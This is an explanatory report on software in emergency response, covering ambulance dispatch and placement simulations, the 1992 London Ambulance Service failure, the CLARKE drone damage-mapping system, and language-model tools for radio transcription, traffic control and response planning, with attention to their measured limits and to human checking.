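Ten futures are too few to settle a close decision reliably. In the two-ambulance example with p at 15 percent, Y is better by only six seconds on average. But the software would recommend X 54 percent of the time, because that is how often at most one of ten random futures contains a second call. The group's later planner sampled 50 futures, which reduces this randomness but takes longer.

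### Results for Nashville

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained their prediction model on 9,345 traffic accidents in Nashville, then tested the dispatch software in simulation on 1,386 later ones. They compared it with sending the nearest vehicle. Real crews also attend many other incidents, so the team repeated the test with smaller fleets to imitate that strain. The last column shows the savings averaged over all 1,386 accidents.

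| Vehicles | Dispatches changed | Average saving on each (seconds) | Average saving over all accidents (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (full fleet) | 5 | 38.7 | 0.1 |
| 13 | 14 | 2.2 | less than 0.1 |
| 6 | 99 | 15.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 150 | 34.9 | 3.8 |

With the full fleet, the nearest vehicle was almost always the right one to send. In the test with 13 vehicles, the average change in waiting time was small because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Among the accidents that benefited, the median saving was more than 200 seconds, but one victim waited over 200 seconds longer than under the nearest-vehicle rule. The software did not consider how serious an accident was, so that victim could have been the most badly hurt.

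The group then questioned whether software should optimise dispatch at all, and whether doing so is feasible once someone is waiting. *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems* (2020) points out that a human dispatcher with ordinary software sends a vehicle within five to ten seconds. Mukhopadhyay adds that, according to first responders, services can be ethically and legally required to send the closest vehicle to critical incidents. Because severity is hard to judge, services send the closest vehicle to many other incidents too.

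The group's next planner therefore always sent the nearest vehicle and optimised where to position vehicles. *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities* (Pettet, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2021) describes the planner, which divides Nashville into five to seven regions. One part of the software shares out the 26 vehicles among the regions, and another uses tree search to position them within each region. On calls simulated from the city's past accident rates, the planner cut the average response time by 7.5 seconds compared with keeping vehicles at fixed stations, as most cities do. The saving grew to about 22 seconds when the team added surges such as rush hours and football games, and to about 82 seconds with three vehicles out of service at once.

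The slowest responses improved most. In the test with steady call rates, the upper quartile of response times (the time that a quarter of responses exceed) fell by about 71 seconds, while the average fell by only 7.5 seconds. Some of the quicker responses probably became slower, because free vehicles no longer clustered where most calls came from.

Tree search took about three minutes to compute each placement decision. The nearest vehicle left at once, so no caller waited for the computer, but its area had less cover in the meantime. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search with a learned policy, trained on thousands of simulated calls, that decides in 0.22 seconds. The policy also cut response times by five to 13 seconds more than tree search did, in a city where the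 average was about 4.8 minutes. Training for the larger regions, however, took up to 14 days.

Both planners scored placements by response times alone, although the 2024 one kept journeys short when it moved vehicles between regions. Crews get less rest if they drive to a new waiting place after every nearby call, and a service short of paramedics may not want to tire them to respond a few seconds faster.

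### Other simulations, 2024–2026

Rautenstrauß and Schiffer used past 911 calls from San Francisco to compute the best dispatches and waiting places for ambulances, as if every call were known in advance. They then trained a model to imitate those decisions without that knowledge. In simulation, the model cut the mean response time by up to 30 percent compared with current practice, such as sending the closest ambulance and returning it to a fixed station. This is the largest recent gain; earlier methods had gained 7 to 10 percent in comparable set-ups.

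"Up to" refers to the best result among several scenarios, and the simulation leaves out the time a crew takes to set off. If a crew takes one minute to set off and five to drive, cutting the drive by 30 percent shortens the whole response by 25 percent. That would still be far more than the Nashville planners saved. The San Francisco model controls both dispatch and where vehicles wait, which may explain part of the difference, but the cities, fleets and baselines also differ.

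Some ways of protecting future callers make the service worse. *New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2024) describes an early measure of "preparedness", meaning how well the remaining vehicles could answer new calls, that performed worse than the nearest-vehicle rule in a later test. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) offers a new measure that does better. Its policy was among the best on response time in most cases, but not when ambulances were scarce, because the underlying model assumes that most ambulances come from a nearby station. The 2019 Nashville software showed the opposite pattern and changed most dispatches when vehicles were scarce. A service that wants help during shortages should therefore test a planner under those conditions and not rely on its average performance.

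Travel time is another weak point in the simulations. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) improves on a fixed estimate by getting new predictions from Google's route service as the simulated ambulance moves along its route. This accounts for changing traffic, but the recorded journey time is still made up of predictions. A real ambulance may arrive sooner with its siren on, or may lose minutes finding the right entrance to a housing estate.

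### London, October 1992

All of these simulations give the software correct information about the vehicles. A real control room may not have it, as the London Ambulance Service discovered on 26 October 1992. The main account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The authority managed the service it was investigating, but the three investigators came from outside. According to Hansard (1993), the record of the UK Parliament, the health secretary had asked for the inquiry and accepted that it found failures on all sides.

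The service covered 6.8 million residents and received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Staff wrote each call on a paper form, a conveyor belt carried the forms across the room, and allocators for three divisions of London chose the ambulances. Managers wanted to replace this process in one step with software that would locate vehicles automatically and choose the ambulance for most calls. The software would follow rules written by programmers and would not learn from data. A small company that had never built such a system won the contract.

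For months before the launch, staff used the software with paper copies of each call, and allocators could correct a vehicle's status or override a proposal. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers took away the paper, rearranged the room, merged the three divisions and told staff to use only the computer's proposals. The software had not changed significantly, and the service carried fewer emergency patients that day than the October average, so neither new code nor unusual demand explains the collapse.

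The trouble began with incorrect data on vehicles' positions and statuses. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the ambulance. Radio black spots blocked some messages, and crews under pressure sometimes pressed the wrong button or none. Some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Staff could cope with the errors while there were few calls. As calls increased, the software sent two ambulances to one incident, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free.

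The software produced an exception message whenever something did not fit, and unanswered messages generated more messages. The queue of messages slowed the computer and pushed older entries off the top of the screen, where staff could miss them. At one point staff cleared the queue to speed up the system, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. The software also took longer to choose a vehicle as the free ones became more distant, so it slowed down when the service was busiest.

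Meanwhile, patients who were still waiting called again. The software did not recognise every repeat call, and there were too few people to answer them. The average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes. Managers had told crews and controllers to keep radio conversations to a minimum, which removed a way of correcting wrong dispatches.

On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to paper copies and let ambulance stations help choose the vehicle. The same software then worked reasonably well for a week. On 4 November it crashed because of a programming error that used up a little memory each time a vehicle set out. The backup computer did not take over because nobody had tested it with the printers attached. The crash caused little disruption because it happened shortly after 2 a.m. and staff now had paper to fall back on.

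Newspapers reported that patients had died because of the delays, but the inquiry noted that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. This does not show that the delays were harmless, because a court can rarely say whether an earlier ambulance would have saved a particular patient.

### Faults that a learned system would share

A learned system would depend on accurate vehicle positions, as London's did. The policies for Nashville and San Francisco take every vehicle's location and status as inputs, and a wrong input produces a wrong recommendation however well the policy was trained. Satellite positioning has made locations more reliable since 1992, but a crew can still forget to report that it is free. Repeat calls could do more damage than they did in London, because software that counts them as new incidents may also forecast more demand in that area and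 move more ambulances there.

A policy that decides in 0.22 seconds would avoid the slow computation, at least for placement, but staff would still have to deal with a growing queue of exceptions. A learned system also adds a weakness, because its training may not include a night when half of the status reports are wrong. Pettet and colleagues simulated broken-down vehicles, but it is much easier for software to plan around a vehicle it correctly lists as out of service than one it wrongly lists as free.

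Any dispatch software can also stop working. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) concerns a later failure. By then, the service had several layers of contingency plans that covered IT faults. Staff get less practice with a paper fallback as the software becomes more reliable.

The inquiry still supported computer dispatch but recommended introducing it in stages, with proposed vehicles at first "only as suggestions to human allocators". It said call-takers should be allowed to send a proposed vehicle themselves only after everyone had full confidence in the proposals, and only if the vehicle was within about ten minutes of the incident. *The Application of Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation to Ambulance Dispatch* (2020), a study carried out with the service, describes the service's way of assigning ambulances as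 still largely manual. In the study's simulations, automatic assignment gave shorter predicted response times.

### When a dispatcher should override

The designers of London's software needed staff to trust it completely, because it would work less well if they regularly second-guessed it. But on 26 October the staff had information that was missing from the computer, and they no longer had a way to act on it. A dispatcher should override the software whenever a crew, caller or colleague provides newer information, for example that a road is closed or that an ambulance has already left the hospital.

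A planner that looks ahead makes some errors harder to recognise. In London, a distant ambulance sent past a closer one was a sign that the computer had lost track of a vehicle. Planning software may send the more distant ambulance as part of its plan, and the dispatcher can't tell this from a tracking error unless the screen shows the reason. With Nashville's full fleet, the 2019 software chose a vehicle other than the nearest about once in 277 accidents, so a dispatcher would get little practice in judging such cases.

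The screen could show the two arrival times, the age of each vehicle's position, the estimated chance of a second call and the chance at which the advice would change. For the two ambulances, that might be "X 6 minutes, Y 8 minutes, second call 16 percent, changes at 14". A dispatcher who sees this can still send X, which adds about 14 seconds of expected delay compared with sending Y. If the chance of a second call were 50 percent, sending X would add five minutes, and the dispatcher would need a better reason than X being closer.

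If the caller may be dying, the dispatcher should send the nearest suitable ambulance, whatever the forecast for the next hour. The planners tested on Nashville treat all incidents alike, and only the dispatcher can know that this caller's life may be at risk. The service should write down the nearest-ambulance rule in advance, whatever the law requires (the EU's AI Act lists dispatch systems among its high-risk uses), because nobody can weigh probabilities in the five to ten seconds a dispatch normally takes.

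Placement is a safer job to give to software than dispatch. If the software moves an idle ambulance to the wrong corner, no caller is waiting yet and a supervisor has some minutes to move it back. Placement also shows larger gains in simulation. With a full fleet in Nashville, better placement saved at least 7.5 seconds per call on average and smarter dispatch saved about a tenth of a second, although the two tests used different sets of incidents.

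### Unequal service between districts

Software that minimises the average response time for a whole city will favour districts with many calls. In the two-ambulance example, the first caller lives outside the busy district and waits two minutes longer so that the district stays covered. If p is above 1/7 most afternoons, the delay keeps falling on the same neighbourhood, and its usual wait rises from six minutes to eight.

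*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (2024) measured this effect for police cars by comparing average response times for two groups in the population. The times differed under every policy, but the gap was especially large when the software optimised response without regard to fairness. A version designed to serve the groups more equally narrowed the gap. In that test, it gave up part of the improvement in speed but still responded faster overall than the simple rule used as a baseline.

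Biased records can make the inequality worse without anyone noticing. Mukhopadhyay warns that people often do not report crashes that cause no severe injuries, and that existing police practice can produce data biased against particular communities. If residents of one district are slower to call for help because they distrust the authorities or do not speak the language, the software will forecast fewer calls there and station fewer vehicles nearby. Slower responses may discourage more people from calling, which would lower the next forecast further.

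A service can set a minimum standard before it lets the software optimise. Mukhopadhyay describes the Double Standard Model, which gives every area some cover and more to the areas where most incidents occur. With two ambulances for the busy and quiet districts in the placement example, the unrestricted formula puts both in the busy district and provides timely cover for 9.1 calls a day. Requiring one ambulance in each district lowers that total to 8.4 but raises the quiet district's cover from nothing to 70 percent of its calls. The software can calculate the cover under each placement, but elected officials should choose between them because they answer to the residents of both districts.

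## Damage maps drawn by AI from drone and satellite images

Dispatch software needs incident locations, but people in the streets worst hit by a hurricane or tornado may have no phone service to report them. Emergency managers therefore also look for damage from the air. At recent disasters, drone teams brought back between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the specialists at the scene could examine. AI can grade the damage to buildings and roads in such images within minutes. The resulting map only informs emergency managers, who decide where to send search teams and which roads to use.

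The best-documented system is CLARKE, from Texas A&M University. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes it as the first AI system to grade damage to buildings in drone images during a federally declared US disaster. Similar systems for satellite images were used earlier, for example after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Nearly all the evidence on CLARKE comes from its developers, although they report its failures in detail.

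### From the drone flight to the damage grade

The drone flies over the area with its camera pointing straight down. Software on a laptop stitches the pictures into an orthomosaic, a single image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The drone team sends this image to a data manager, by upload or on a storage drive, and the data manager runs CLARKE.

CLARKE takes building outlines from a public Microsoft dataset instead of searching the image for buildings. Another AI program traced those outlines from satellite images. CLARKE's road lines come from the public map OpenStreetMap. It then grades every pixel and combines the results inside each outline into one grade for the building. "Minor damage" includes missing roof tiles, "major damage" includes a partly collapsed wall or roof, and "destroyed" includes complete collapse. The other two grades are "no damage" and "un-classified",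 which means that the outline has no obvious building under it.

The data manager checks the output and puts it in a shared folder for emergency managers. Search teams can then start with the addresses marked as destroyed, and drivers can avoid roads marked as blocked. At first CLARKE produced mainly map files, but during Hurricane Debby in 2024 the one mapping specialist at an operations centre was soon overloaded, so the developers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. Murphy told DRONELIFE (2025) that some agencies want only the spreadsheet and others only the coloured map.

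### Training data and test results

CLARKE was trained on a dataset described in *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024), which was built from drone flights at ten US disasters between 2017 and 2023. The disasters were six hurricanes, a tornado outbreak, a wildfire, a volcanic eruption and the collapse of an apartment block in Florida. The dataset contains 52 orthomosaics and 21,716 buildings. A group of 130 people graded the damage to the buildings by eye, and reviewers then checked their work.

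The developers trained the building model on six of these disasters and tested it on the other four. The test is demanding and realistic because the next disaster will also be new to the software. But Hurricane Ian accounted for 81 percent of the 17,624 training buildings, and the only wildfire and the only tornado outbreak were in the test set. The model was therefore not trained on wildfire damage, although DroneXL (2025) wrongly suggests that training on all ten disasters equipped CLARKE to recognise it.

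The developers measured the result with an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of buildings given a grade that deserve it, and recall is the share of buildings deserving a grade that receive it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro F1 score averages this over the five grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. The best model scored 0.554 on the 4,092 test buildings, compared with 0.175 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect map. A map with that score is useful for a first look at a neighbourhood but not reliable enough for deciding what to do with a particular house.

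### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

After Debby and Helene in 2024, CLARKE graded 415 buildings in Florida in about 18 minutes of computing. Murphy claimed in DroneXL that it could grade 2,000 homes in seven minutes, a rate about 12 times as high. Computing time also depends on the image, so the number of homes is a poor guide to speed. In a later exercise, CLARKE spent more than two minutes on an image with no buildings.

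The images took much longer to arrive than to process. Debby reached Florida on 5 August and a drone photographed the damage on 6 August, but the developers waited about another day for the pictures, so the map was about two days behind the storm. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that images from all the flights took about a day to arrive because wireless links were weak and crews needed the links for more urgent work. In Pennsylvania, an aircraft photographed flooding from Debby's remnants on 16 August, 11 days after the storm reached Florida.

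During Helene, the field team shrank its image of Dekle Beach, Florida, to 15 megabytes to send it quickly. Each pixel then covered 25 centimetres of ground, which was much coarser than in the images used to train CLARKE, so the developers judged its output invalid and withheld it. When they later ran CLARKE on the full-resolution image, the grades were different for 38 of the 46 buildings (82.6 percent). In another case during Helene, someone carried an image to the emergency managers by hand, and CLARKE could not process it until the field teams had left.

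CLARKE's developers acknowledge that they have no meaningful measure of its effect on the response. They argue that processing images in the field could allow decisions to be made at least a day earlier, but neither deployment tested this.

### Operator training and the exercise of May 2026

The developers then trained 91 emergency workers from 57 agencies, though DRONELIFE reports about 90 people from 53 agencies. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use CLARKE in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said "maybe" and one said no. Their questions were mostly about fitting the output into their existing work, and only one was about how the developers had evaluated the model.

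In Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, Manzini reports that Florida emergency managers in tabletop exercises were open to 50 percent accuracy if the information came within a day. That may be reasonable when the alternative is no information, but it depends on the kind of errors. Overstating minor roof damage wastes some visits, while missing collapsed houses may send search teams to the wrong streets.

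A larger trial took place on 19 May 2026, in an exercise with drone teams from 20 agencies and other organisations in Florida and Missouri. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLARKE took 3.5 minutes on average to grade the buildings and roads in each of nine orthomosaics. Uploading each one took roughly an hour, though nobody recorded exact times. The mobile network was intact, so uploads would probably take longer after a real hurricane. The developers expected Florida to use the building grades in the 2026 hurricane season.

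### How high accuracy can hide destroyed buildings

Suppose a town has 1,000 buildings and a tornado destroys 20 of them. The software marks 15 buildings as destroyed, but only five of those really are.

| | Marked destroyed | Marked as standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really destroyed | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Really standing | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

The map classifies 975 of 1,000 buildings correctly, so its accuracy is 97.5 percent. Yet it misses 15 of the 20 destroyed buildings, and two-thirds of the addresses it gives a search team are false alarms. A blank map that marked every building as standing would be 98 percent accurate but would identify no destroyed buildings. The F1 score for destroyed buildings, which falls with both misses and false alarms, is only 0.29 for the first map and zero for the blank one.

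The 2026 exercise had the same imbalance. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, and none of it came from a disaster. CLARKE scored 0.834 for buildings on micro F1, which is the same as accuracy when every building has one grade, but a map that marked every building as undamaged could have scored about 0.90. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but still call the building assessment "mature". The exercise shows that the process works from flight to finished map, but it is very weak evidence that CLARKE can find destroyed homes.

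### Outlines that miss the building

*Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) measured how far 21,619 building outlines were from the buildings in drone images. The average shift was 2.77 metres. If the outline of a house ten metres square is shifted sideways by that much, 28 percent of the area inside it falls on the garden or the house next door, and the software includes that area when it grades the building's damage.

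Errors in satellite positions, in the tracing of outlines, in the drone's satellite navigation and in the stitching of pictures all contribute to the shift, as does the coarser detail of the satellite images used for the outlines. The shift varies in size and direction even within one orthomosaic, so a checker cannot correct it by moving the whole map the same distance in one direction.

On the test set, using uncorrected outlines lowered the macro F1 score only from 0.554 to 0.524. The effect was much larger at Dekle Beach, where correcting the outlines changed 18 of 46 grades (39.1 percent). The developers' main paper calls this a 39.1 percent loss of performance, but the figure is the share of grades that changed and does not show how many were right before or after. Correcting the outlines by hand took only 13 adjustments, because each one also served nearby buildings. A whole county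 would need far more adjustments, and making them delays the map.

### Satellite and drone images give different grades

A satellite covers a whole county at once, but each pixel spans 30 to 80 centimetres, compared with about two to five for a drone. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They had people grade damage to 15,814 buildings from satellite images after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian, then compared the results with existing grades from drone images. People made both sets of grades, so the differences do not come from a model's mistakes.

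Damage grades from drone and satellite images disagreed for at least 29 percent of buildings. Careless grading is unlikely to explain the gap, because grades from two satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7.4 percent of the time. Damage generally looked less severe in satellite images. Buildings graded "major damage" from drone images were about 2.4 times as likely to be graded "no damage" or "minor damage" from satellite images as "major damage". Both sources gave nearly the same total number of destroyed buildings. Satellite images may therefore be adequate for finding flattened districts, but they are a poor basis for deciding which standing houses are safe.

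Drone grades can also be wrong, because neither drone nor satellite images show water damage inside a house with an intact roof. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the developers are comparing drone data from Hurricane Ian with ground assessments by FEMA, the US federal disaster agency. Until that work is complete, CLARKE's test scores measure how well it agrees with people who looked at the same images, which is easier than agreeing with an inspector who visits the house.

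After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people in Lake Charles, Louisiana, misgraded damage in drone images, and repairable houses were demolished as a result, according to a National Academies study cited by Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues. The agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. A day-old image may justify sending a search team, but there is time to inspect a house in person before demolishing it.

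### Landscapes and buildings absent from training

CLARKE did poorly on the Pennsylvania images, probably because its training data came mostly from flat coasts and included no mountains. It had no obvious difficulty with the two Missouri sites in the 2026 exercise, but those sites had too little damage to test every grade.

Large buildings were another problem in the exercise. CLARKE graded a long, intact factory as "un-classified", possibly because the training data contained few commercial buildings. Someone who read only the spreadsheet could conclude that the factory was gone. Microsoft's dataset also had a single outline for an entire apartment complex, so CLARKE could give the complex only one grade, even if only one wing had collapsed.

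The developers have not published how much each gap in the training data lowers the score. An overall score for a new disaster would not show this either if most of the buildings were wooden houses like those in the training data and the only building unlike them was a hospital, because an error on one building would barely change the score.

### Maps of passable roads

Roads are harder to grade than houses because one fallen tree can block a kilometre of undamaged road. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, labelled 657 kilometres of road in the same drone images. About 9 percent of the road lines did not line up with the real road. The version of CLARKE used at Debby and Helene sorted roads into three groups. On the test set, its F1 score was 0.91 for clear roads, 0.26 for roads that were fully blocked or impossible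 to judge, and 0.005 for partly blocked roads. It was good at recognising clear roads, which make up most of the network, but almost useless at finding partial blockages.

Users of these maps made this weakness more dangerous because they inspected roads marked as damaged but largely ignored those marked as clear. They corrected false alarms but left missed blockages for drivers to discover. They told the developers that they tolerated false alarms far better than misses and would accept more errors to get a map sooner.

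In the 2026 exercise, CLARKE instead overestimated the damage. It marked 35.3 percent of the road length as damaged when about 5 percent was, and in one orthomosaic it marked nearly 80 percent as totally damaged. Road lines that ran onto the verge seem to have been the main cause, along with shadows, trees and dark asphalt. The developers concluded that the road maps were not ready for operational use.

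Errors on this scale would make automatic routing unreliable. DroneXL reports that CLARKE includes a route planner that guides responders around blocked roads. If the software wrongly marked three in ten clear stretches of road as blocked, and the errors were independent, a route of five clear stretches would appear open only 17 percent of the time. A person who doubts a warning can check the image, but a planner that treats every warning as a closure would send ambulances on unnecessary detours.

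### What a checker can correct and what needs a visit

For Hurricanes Debby and Helene, the developers checked every building's damage grade before delivering it. A checker can correct many errors using the image alone, but some errors can't be seen from above.

| Problem | What the checker can do with the image | What needs a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Outline lies partly on a garden | Move it and run the software again | Usually nothing |
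| Shadow or dark asphalt marked as damage | Correct the grade | The road surface, if trees hide it |
| Image too coarse to grade | Withhold the map and ask for the original | The buildings, if no better image arrives |
| House stands in floodwater | Note the water around it | Damage inside and to the structure |
| Water or mud covers a road | Mark it as covered | Depth, and whether the road still exists underneath |
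| Building has collapsed | Confirm the collapse | Whether anyone is inside |

Checking only the buildings marked as damaged would not find the destroyed ones that the software missed. In the tornado example, a random check of 100 of the 985 buildings marked as standing has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of the 15 missed ones. Finding one is enough to show that the map is unreliable, but on average the check finds only one or two. People would find the others only by looking through the remaining images or searching the streets.

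According to Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, the person checking the damage map needs to be skilled in machine learning, and a field team may not have such a person. Running CLARKE on a laptop beside the drone team would avoid slow uploads and produce the map within minutes, but the skilled checker might be in another city without the image. The laptop could send the checker small cut-outs of the buildings marked as destroyed and of a random sample of the rest, which would need far less bandwidth than the whole orthomosaic.

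Emergency managers usually have no direct contact with the drone team or the data manager, so they may open a map from the shared folder without knowing that its images are two days old or that nobody has checked the outlines. Each map should show the time of the flight, the size of a pixel on the ground and the name of the person who checked it. In a flood, the time of the flight can matter most. When Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues compared damage grades from satellite and drone images, they left out one area because the flooding looked substantially different in the two sets of images.

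## Language models that read live reports and draft response plans

Emergency managers who receive a damage map usually also read dispatch logs, weather bulletins and radio messages. Several companies and research groups want a language model to do much of that reading and draft a response plan. Because the model has no live data, most of the engineering work is in supplying it with the right text.

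### From a radio message to a drafted plan

In the invented grass fire near the Californian town, speech recognition would first turn the 911 calls and radio messages into text. A language model would pick out the place, the type of incident, any injuries and the time, and write them into an incident report. The software would then search the agency's written procedures for passages that match the report and add them to the model's input. This technique, called retrieval, lets an agency change a procedure without retraining the model.

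The model looks up facts that change by the minute by writing a query, such as a request for all free fire engines within ten kilometres. Ordinary software runs the query on the vehicle list and returns the answer as text. The model can query a map of roads and evacuation zones in the same way. It then drafts a plan for the incident commander's approval. Many designs split this work among several "agents". An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that has its own instructions and tools and passes its output to other agents.

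The format of the data can also affect the plan. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, connected language models to satellite detections of Californian wildfires. Their software groups nearby detections into one fire and looks up the population, terrain, weather and nearest fire stations in databases. It then gives the model a short text with fixed fields and a unit for every number, and marks missing values as missing. If the software wrote zero for a missing wind speed, the model might plan for a calm day. The software also rejects answers that have the wrong units or fall outside a set range, although an answer can pass both checks and still be wrong.

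### C2AI and the gas explosion

C2AI, short for command-and-control AI, applies this design to a whole emergency response. Leidos, a US government contractor, and the chip company NVIDIA began working on it in 2024. The fullest description is *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike*, a Leidos article republished by SustainabilityHQ. The developers invented the article's scenario, a gas explosion in a city, to illustrate how C2AI should work.

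After the explosion, one agent transcribes the 911 calls and the responders' radio traffic. An orchestration agent passes the call transcripts to another agent, which writes incident reports with the locations and the number and severity of injuries, and shows them to the 911 operators. Other agents search city camera feeds for smoke, damage and crashes. A planning agent combines all this with the list of available vehicles and the agency's procedures, and recommends what to send.

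A building then partly collapses. A camera agent reports a large hole and "no visible signs of fire or individuals exhibiting signs of distress". Within seconds embers appear, and the planning agent adds a fire truck and prompts the incident commander to confirm or revise the plan. The commander expects the fire to grow and orders another engine and a ladder truck. Moments later the camera agent reports fire through five floors.

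The commander improves the plan by anticipating something no feed shows yet. Leidos does not discuss two weaknesses of the camera report. The report is out of date within seconds, and a camera outside a collapsed building cannot show whether people are under the rubble. If the next agent shortened the report to "no casualties", the plan would wrongly rule out casualties that the camera could not have shown.

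NVIDIA's *Leidos Uses AI Agents to Cut Response Times and Boost Coordination* claims quicker action and better outcomes but gives no measurements. The developers built and demonstrated C2AI with synthetic 911 calls and computer-generated scenes of accidents and damaged buildings. Nothing published so far shows how well it handles real callers, who may shout, give the wrong road or hang up. Leidos plans to run C2AI on servers near the incident, which would reduce its dependence on a distant data centre.

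### Watch Duty's radio tool

Watch Duty, a US nonprofit, runs a wildfire alert app that had more than 16 million users last year. Its reporters, many of them volunteers, listen to fire service radio and publish what they can verify. Each reporter monitors up to 20 channels, and much of the traffic is faint, full of static and in firefighters' jargon. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes a tool that transcribes the radio and flags possible new fires in under 30 seconds. Google engineers spent six months building it with Watch Duty, using more than 20,000 hours of recordings.

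Google measures the tool by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

On poor-quality radio audio, the error rate fell from 38 to 22.34 percent, or from between seven and eight errors in a 20-word message to four or five. This is a large improvement, but the text is still too unreliable to act on alone. If errors fell evenly on all words, a three-word address would come through intact a little under half the time, up from about a quarter.

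People therefore still verify each incident before Watch Duty sends an alert. The tool mainly lets them cover more channels. It transcribes about 400 active feeds, which would otherwise require at least 20 people listening at all times. A flawed transcript is good enough if it contains a phrase like "brush fire", because a reporter can then replay the audio.

Google's example of success is the Railroad Fire in Washington state in July 2026. The tool flagged the first radio dispatch at night, Watch Duty's team verified the fire, and the app sent its first overnight Critical Alert, which sounds even on a silenced phone. Google says the head start helped residents leave before the flames reached homes. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from one fire how much later a reporter would have noticed the dispatch without the tool. All these figures come from Google, which gave Watch Duty $2 million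 in 2024. They do not include how often the tool misses a fire or raises a false alarm.

### Virtual Traffic Police

A language model can also adjust the settings of older software without replacing it. *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this at a simulated road junction, where a conventional controller chose which direction got a green light but did not take account of accidents. The added language model reads a short description of an incident and changes the weights that the controller gives to each lane.

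One of their two controllers works roughly like this:

priority of a green light = sum over its lanes of (lane weight × queue)

Suppose 30 cars are waiting on the western approach and 12 on the northern one, and both approaches have a weight of 1. The western approach gets the green light, which is wasted if an accident has blocked that approach. Setting the western weight to 0 gives the green light to the north. In one test with a blocked lane, the model set the weight to 0.5 when it had no past incidents to consult. In this example, that would still put the western approach ahead, 15 to 12, and waste the green light. When the model had two similar past incidents in its input, it set the weight to 0.

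The tests used DeepSeek-V3 and ChatGPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced both. When traffic was heavy and an accident blocked a whole approach, the average delay fell from 306 to 232 seconds, or by 24 percent. With a more advanced controller, which plans several steps ahead, it fell by 14 percent. With the simpler controller, it fell by only 4 percent when roadworks closed some of the lanes.

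Results varied more for incidents with no match in the system's records. The table gives results for the simpler controller in heavy traffic. After the first attempt, the language model graded its own answer and stored the grade, which it could use in the second attempt.

| Test | Model | Controller alone | Model with brief instructions | Full system, first attempt | Full system, second attempt |
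|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ambulance delay | DeepSeek-V3 | 98 s | 65 s | 5 s | 0 s |
| Average ambulance delay | ChatGPT-4o | 98 s | 72 s | 71 s | 6 s |
| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time | DeepSeek-V3 | 30% | 4% | 84% | 99% |
| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time | ChatGPT-4o | 30% | 16% | 98% | 99% |

With only brief instructions, both models made the crossing more dangerous than the controller did alone. The second attempts look excellent, but they repeated the same incident, and responders rarely get that chance in a real emergency. Letting a model grade itself is also risky, because a wrong answer that passes goes into the records and can mislead later decisions.

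The system makes these changes without human approval, but within narrow limits. The controller chooses only among sets of green lights that are safe together, and keeps each set on for 15 to 45 seconds. A wrong weight can therefore waste time or hold up an ambulance, but it should not send crossing traffic into the same space. The design assumes the description of the incident is correct. If a driver reports the wrong lane, the model may give an open lane a weight of 0.

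Road traffic is one of the better-studied uses of language models in operations, but almost none of the systems have been used outside the laboratory. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 127 reports and found 97 that tested a system on stored data or in simulation, one supervised live pilot and no system in sustained routine use. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 systems, including Virtual Traffic Police, and also found none in sustained routine use and none with substantial evidence on how the system fails.

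### Tests of drafted plans

RAND's survey concluded that nobody yet knows how well general-purpose language models suit emergency management, and the few direct tests give only a partial answer. The most detailed, *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), gave 14 models 233 tasks and descriptions of 26 specialised tools, such as a rain forecaster, a flood-depth model and a damage grader. Each task required a plan of one to nine steps. A plan might involve forecasting the rain, converting the data to another format and passing it to the flood-depth model. It counted as correct only if every step used the right tool and inputs and came in the right order.

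Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 73.4 percent of plans correct, and GPT-5.4 reached 65.7 percent, each with its best of five prompting methods. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so current scores are probably higher. The smallest model tested, Ministral-3B, got no more than 37 percent right with any prompt, which matters for agencies that want a small model they can run on a laptop when the network fails.

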